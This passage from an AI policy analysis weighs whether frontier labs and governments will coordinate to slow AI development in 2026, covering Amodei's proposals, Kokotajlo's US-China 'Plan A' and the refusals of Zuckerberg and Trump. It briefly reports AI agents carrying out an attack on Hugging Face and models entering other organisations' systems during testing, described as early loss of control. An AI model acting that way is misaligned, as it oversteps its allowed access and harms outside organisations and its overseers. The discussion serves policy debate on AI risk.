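Other developers kept releasing models. xAI released Grok 4.6 on August 12, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, according to 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6, claiming GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5-level intelligence* (2026). Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the September incident at OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on September 30, the day before OpenAI resumed training, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). By mid-November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released more models.

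These releases fit Karnofsky's prediction, but they are weak evidence for it. A company that launches a model in August has usually been training it for months, so a launch reveals little about how fast the company is working that week. Both views also predict that rivals will carry on when one company pauses alone, and each kind of rival in the example above races in that situation.

A better test is how developers respond to an offer to slow down together. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly proposed this. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers needed to control their pace, and Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join them.

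Public statements of support commit companies to little. The only specific promise was OpenAI's, to match Anthropic in letting outside evaluators work inside the company. By November it had admitted evaluators who were at least "somewhat embedded", as Mowshowitz put it. OpenAI thus copied a measure that let it keep building models, as Karnofsky's argument about safeguards that burden companies little would predict. No developer is known to have slowed its training because a rival did. Anthropic paused some of its work, but only after finding incidents involving its own models.

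The evidence suggests that some developers might accept a verified joint slowdown, but at least one leading company did not want one. One refusal could prevent a voluntary agreement, because the other companies would fear losing ground to the company that stayed out.

### Who asked governments to act

After the summer's incidents, employees and some leaders of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that called for greater coordination on the speed of development. Axios described it as a joint effort by all the frontier companies, but Anthropic wrote only that many of its employees and some of its senior leaders had signed. The signatures show that concern about the speed of development is widely shared in the industry, but they do not oblige any company to slow down.

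Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic adopted the first proposal on its own, but the other two need rivals or governments to take part. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, Amodei then wrote a second essay setting out five things that AI legislation should include.

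Coordinating the industry's pace requires some way to measure it. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word in a text (lower is better), and has published figures for its own models over time. A shared measure could help outsiders tell whether developers were speeding up. But perplexity describes a model before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to act as an agent, so it could miss some of the progress behind the 2026 incidents.

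On September 9, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Such rules would also bind OpenAI's rivals, and could keep a cautious company from losing customers to a less cautious one. They might also replace stricter state laws, an outcome favored by Leading the Future, the political committee that OpenAI's president helps to fund.

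Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, and his colleagues propose a far larger measure called "Plan A", an agreement between the United States and China to prevent AI systems from rapidly improving their successors. He described it in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded a week after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents. He sees the attack as an early example of people losing control of AI, and expects that more capable systems with longer-term goals would do much more damage.

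Under the plan, AI would keep improving, but slowly enough that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years. Each government would regulate its own companies. Developers would publish what happens in their main training centres, so that researchers could look for dangerous practices and each country could check on the other. Several companies in different countries would reach similar abilities, which would keep any one from gaining too much power. If the agreement collapsed, either side could have the other's newer data centres shut down or destroyed, to stop anyone from resuming the race with far more computing power than before.

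Kokotajlo thinks inspectors could enforce this because about 99% of the computing power suitable for AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. He estimates that the checking equipment would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new centre. He doubts that a secret project using smuggled chips could keep up with declared projects.

The plan puts the chance that governments adopt it, or something like it, at only 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo estimates a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do. He also thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the race continues. If that means a 50% chance, and losing control counts as a catastrophe, the plan would remove 35 percentage points of risk. A campaign that raised its chance of adoption by just one percentage point would cut the risk by 0.35 points.

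The simplest argument for ambitious government action is that an unlikely agreement can be worth pursuing if it would prevent enough harm. But the figures are personal judgements about unprecedented events, and nobody knows how much effort it would take to raise the chance of adoption by one percentage point. Kokotajlo has also changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to do the same.

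### Why Zuckerberg and Trump refused

Zuckerberg suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If each company can hold back a dangerous model, companies do not need to slow down together. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra partly supports this argument. But it depends on every developer noticing the danger in time, and Anthropic took months to discover that its models had entered other organisations' systems. Delaying a release also does not prevent harm during testing, which is when most of the models in the 2026 incidents caused it.

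According to iDNES.cz, Trump has argued that AI development cannot be held back, and he does not fear that AI may escape human control. At the signing of the accord, he stressed the "unbelievable growth" he expected from the technology. He created the Super Intelligence Force partly to keep the United States ahead of other countries, and he trusts the companies to police themselves. They gave him some grounds for that trust when they stopped work and improved their safeguards after the incidents without a federal order, but the incidents happened while they were policing themselves.

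Trump's concern about losing the lead is harder to answer, because a law that slowed only American developers could help their competitors abroad. Kokotajlo replies that Chinese developers make much of their progress by building on American work, so a slowdown in the United States would slow China too. If he is right, the United States could regulate first and lose less of its lead than Trump fears. But the more Chinese developers can advance on their own, the more an American law would need a matching commitment from China.
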